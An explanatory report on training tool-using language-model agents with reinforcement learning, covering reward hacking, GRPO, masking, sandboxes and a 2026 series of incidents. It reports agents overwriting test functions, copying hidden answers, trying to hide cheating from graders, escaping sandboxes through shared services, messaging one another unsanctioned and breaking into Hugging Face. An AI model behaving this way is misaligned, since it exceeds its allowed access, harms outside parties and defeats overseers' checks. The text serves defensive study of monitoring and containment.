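In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for systems more capable than those of the time, and for cases in which even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for existing systems, where developers could usually detect and fix reward hacks.

### Tricks that fit into one step

MONA does not protect against reward hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the policy sometimes wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected output. The penalty for long programs discouraged this, but MONA did not. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an older example of fooling a rater, in which a simulated claw hovered in front of a ball so that a human observer believed it had grabbed the ball.

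Designers can make the steps smaller until an overseer can judge each one, but this is harder when a single answer contains a whole program. *Steering RL Training* trained a Qwen language model on programming problems in which the model's code could overwrite the function that tested it. The model learned to do this within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and did it in 79% of evaluation cases.

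Splitting the episode into steps would not remove the trick, because it fits into one answer. Decoupling would not help either if the grader had to run the program it was grading, because that program could then change its own score. The grader could instead run each program in an environment where the program cannot alter the tests. It could also judge the code by reading it, but the code might still mislead the grader.

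## Training language-model agents that use tools

When developers train a language model to repair software, search the web or operate a desktop, the training system runs commands that the model writes. The model may then be able to overwrite the tests that grade it, which it could not do if it only wrote text. These training systems usually have separate parts for generating text, running commands, scoring results and updating weights, mainly because the jobs need different hardware and software. Whether this separation also makes training safer depends on what the commands can access.

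### One training step

Suppose the policy has to repair a calendar program that mishandles leap years. One step of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The trainer copies its latest weights to the *inference servers*, the machines that generate text.
2. A server gives the policy the task and generates text token by token, storing the probability of each token. It pauses when the text contains a command, such as a request to open a file.
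3. The *tool executor* checks the command, runs it in a *sandbox* (an isolated virtual computer) and adds the output to the text. The policy continues from there, and steps 2 and 3 repeat until it submits a repair or reaches a limit.
4. A grader runs tests on the repaired program and returns a reward, for example 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.
5. The trainer compares the rewards of several attempts and updates the weights.

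*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) contrasts this kind of training, in which a program such as a unit test supplies the reward, with training against a learned model of people's preferences. A program is consistent but checks only what its author thought to check. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

Many trainers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each attempt with others at the same task. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task provides no training signal.

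In its basic form, GRPO applies an attempt's advantage to every token the policy wrote in that attempt. This can reinforce requests that the executor refused. Suppose one of the two successful attempts began with a request to read the hidden tests. The executor refused, and the policy then repaired the program properly. The update makes everything the policy wrote in that attempt more likely, including the refused request.

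A penalty p for the refused request reverses this only if it lowers the attempt's reward below the group's average. With two successes in eight attempts, this requires 1 − p < (2 − p)/8, so p must exceed 6/7 (about 0.86). If all eight attempts pass, any penalty is enough. If only the offending attempt passes, p must exceed 1. A fixed penalty of 0.5 would therefore discourage forbidden requests on easy tasks and reinforce them on hard ones. Designers can avoid this by giving the tokens of a refused command their own negative advantage, whatever the attempt's result.

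### Which tokens the trainer credits

The record of an attempt contains text from several sources, and the trainer should update the policy only on the text the policy wrote.

| Text in the record | Written by | Credited to the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | Designers | No |
| Reasoning and commands | Policy | Yes |
| Refusal, or note of a substituted command | Executor | No |
| Files, search results, error messages | Tools | No |
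| Final answer | Policy | Yes |

The trainer multiplies the terms for all other tokens by zero, which practitioners call *masking*. Masked text still affects the policy, because the policy reads it before writing the next command.

Tool output can make up most of a record. If the policy writes 200 tokens and the tools return 1,800, the trainer masks 90% of the tokens. Without the mask, each success would also train the policy to produce file listings and test reports itself, so it might invent a test result instead of running the test.

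Text from the executor should also be masked. If the policy writes a command to delete a folder and the executor moves the folder to an archive instead, the record should keep the original command as the policy's text and add a masked note about the substitution. If the record contained only the substitute, the trainer would credit the policy with a command it never wrote. Hamilton and colleagues' PPO agents did badly in a similar configuration.

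Masking errors are easy to miss because training appears to run normally. Verma devotes a chapter to one such error that ruins supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate examples.

### Stale and mismatched probabilities

One attempt may take a minute and another an hour. If the trainer does not wait for the slow attempts, their tokens come from older weights than the ones it is now updating. The usual correction is an importance weight, the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the server generated it.

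If the server gave a token a probability of 0.20 and the current weights give it 0.25, the ratio of the current probability to the server's is 1.25. PPO and GRPO limit the effect of ratios outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. With that range, a successful attempt stops raising this token's probability once it reaches 0.24.

The probabilities can also differ even when the weights are the same, because inference servers often use faster software and less precise numbers than the trainer. This matters most for *mixture-of-experts* models. Such a model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A small numerical difference can send a token to different experts and change its probability sharply. Verma traces one case to compressed weights on the server.

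If such a switch raises one token's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the token's ratio is 100, which can distort the update. Multiplying the ratios for a whole attempt does not help, because small differences compound over many tokens, as in Chen and colleagues' *MInTRL*.

Group sequence policy optimization (GSPO) multiplies the ratios for all the policy's tokens and takes the nth root, where n is the number of tokens. In a 1,000-token attempt, a single ratio of 100 changes the result by less than 0.5%. The result is no longer an exact importance weight, but it is much more stable. According to Verma, GSPO stops the collapse that token-by-token ratios cause in mixture-of-experts models.

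### What the executor can restrict

A sandbox limits what a command can affect. OpenAI's report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes sandboxes that limit both the code a model can run and its effects on the outside world.

The restriction on network access is the most important, because it determines whether a mistake can affect anyone else, but it is hard to enforce completely. Agents that write software often need to install packages, so OpenAI let its sandboxes reach an internal service that fetched them. Many sandboxes had no internet connection of their own, but this service did, so a sandbox's isolation also depends on the services it can reach.

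The executor can also withhold credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and use them itself to make approved requests on the policy's behalf. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that stay active even when no job needs them. But an executor cannot withhold credentials that it does not control. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet.

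Many irreversible actions become reversible inside a sandbox. If an agent deletes a database there, the executor can restore it from a saved copy. Nobody can take back an email to a stranger, so a training task that involves email needs a dummy mail server. Records of what the agent did need protection from later changes. OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026, as reported in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, recommend write-once storage for transcripts.

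Limiting run time improves safety as well as saving money. OpenAI found in its technical report on the July incident that agents were more likely to probe their sandbox the longer they worked.

The reward can also make stopping more attractive. If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a policy that faces an impossible task loses nothing by trying something forbidden. If an honest stop earns 0.2, the policy does better by stopping than by making a forbidden attempt that succeeds one time in ten, which earns 0.1 on average. But the policy could also learn to abandon honest attempts with less than a 20% chance of success, so the grader has to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

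### Practising in a copy

A policy that learns by trial and error will do things nobody intended, so exploratory training should take place in a copy of the real system. Developers can copy a software project or a desktop fairly easily. For the web, OpenAI built an "offline world" of stored pages in which models learn to browse, search and use applications, according to its 23 October announcement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

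A drawback of training on a copy is that the policy may learn the copy's quirks. OpenAI describes an agent that had to publish a post on a copy of a social media site. The instructions specified the post's update time, but the site had no function for setting it. The agent gained full control of the machine, changed the time there and received a positive reward. A person given this instruction on a real site would probably have reported that it was impossible. Because the copy was faulty, training rewarded the policy for taking over the machine when a function was missing.

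OpenAI tries to repair faults like this, but says that unstable infrastructure and subtle configuration errors make it hard to ensure that every task in a large training run has a proper solution. Its review found that out-of-bounds probing became more common during one of the runs that produced the main model in the July incident.

Experience in copies of an environment can also lead a policy to mistake the real environment for a copy. OpenAI reported that in a security test run by the outside company Irregular, a configuration error connected the test environment to the internet, and the model broke into a real website that it mistook for part of the simulation. Attacking the site would have been appropriate in a closed simulation, so the safety of the exercise depended entirely on keeping the test environment disconnected from the internet.

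Eventually, a policy also has to work outside the copy. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in sandboxes, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring in the first stage, when it has the least evidence about a model's behaviour. As the model gains access to real systems, safety depends more on its training and on controls built into the product.

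### The July break-in

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models. In many of the training environments, the agents had no internet access and were not allowed to communicate with one another. OpenAI later found that some agents had used a shared internal service to do both. One team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who handled a security incident involving the service in early July did not recognize its significance. They rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed.

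During those evaluations, agents escaped their sandboxes again. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, mainly to look for answers to their tasks. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted roughly 1,200 agents communicating on an unsanctioned message board, although they were meant to be isolated. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion the next day.

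The break-in happened during an evaluation, when the trainer does not update the agents' weights, but earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. According to OpenAI, it gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and earned a high reward. The grader compared the result with the right answer and could not detect how the agent had obtained it.

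Impossible tasks also contributed. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that the agents most involved used very large amounts of reasoning.

Agents tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received, so this part of the separation worked.

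Keeping a grader out of reach prevents a policy from altering it, but a wrong guess about the grader can still lead to harmful behaviour. Some of the agents had read the published version of the evaluation, which checks how an agent found the answer as well as whether it is correct. OpenAI's own version did not check the method. Many agents already had the correct answer but kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy a check that did not exist, which did not raise their scores.

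The executor was meant to control the agents' access to the internet, to one another and to OpenAI's infrastructure, but its restrictions depended on software that the agents could reach and that contained flaws nobody had found. The policy and the executor are separate only to the extent that the sandbox, the grader and the credentials are beyond the policy's reach. This separation has to be tested again for each new model, because a stronger model may get past a boundary that stopped a weaker one.

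OpenAI had other protections that it did not use in the evaluation. For example, its coding product Codex offers an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines commands that need extra permissions before they run, and blocks risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary tests on records from the incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Using the software and instructions from the released product also reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, but this was measured in a single evaluation that OpenAI designed after the incident.

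OpenAI also replayed the incident through an expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easier test than a new incident would be, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this one. In August, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches.

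### The September pause

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer while it strengthened its research systems. On 20 September, another model got past the new restrictions, this time during training.

The agent had to identify a person from clues, using only a stored copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports that the agent's search tool returned irrelevant results, so it looked for other ways to get the answer. It guessed that the task came from a public benchmark, found the benchmark's questions and scoring program in the stored pages, and searched them for the answer. It also found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot.

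The reward already penalised this behaviour correctly but, as in Saunders and colleagues' Atari games, penalties alone did not prevent it. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model.

OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October, after closing the gap and testing its defences further. That month it announced that it would continue training these models without live internet access. The restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Anthropic has also disabled live web access in its internal evaluations, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*.

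Before resuming training, OpenAI had teams of its strongest models attack the training environment, using hundreds of billions of tokens. The models found no route to the internet that they could easily use without the monitors noticing, but they did find ways to escape virtual machines and to pass messages between machines that should have been isolated. OpenAI had kept some outside connections for logging, performance data and authentication, and the models found weaknesses in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI has since fixed flaws and tightened restrictions, but it still needs some connections for monitoring and testing, and these are also possible ways out of the sandbox.

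### A halt that the job cannot ignore

The September incident also exposed a weakness in how runs are stopped. The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as expected, which left staff unsure whether it should have been stopped. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

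In November OpenAI introduced a central halt system called Control Room, described in *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). Each research job has an ID that it must include in every request for text from the inference servers. The servers check with Control Room whether the job may continue. After a halt order, they refuse the job's requests, and its output stops within 35 seconds. The halt can take this long because the servers briefly store recent permissions to cope with the number of requests. If Control Room fails, the servers refuse all requests.

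The halt acts on the servers because research code is spread across many projects and changes often. A job that keeps running after an instruction to stop still cannot get more text from the model. This follows the Singapore Consensus principle that override mechanisms should be outside the agent's reasoning loop.

An agent that issues a command every five seconds can issue seven more in 35 seconds, compared with 1,800 in two and a half hours. Most of the remaining delay comes before the halt order. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aims for its monitors to raise an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The rules also give staff up to 30 minutes to establish that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

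Refusing to generate more text does not stop a program that the agent has already started, so the executor must also be able to shut down the sandbox. Neither measure will stop a program that is already running on somebody else's computer.
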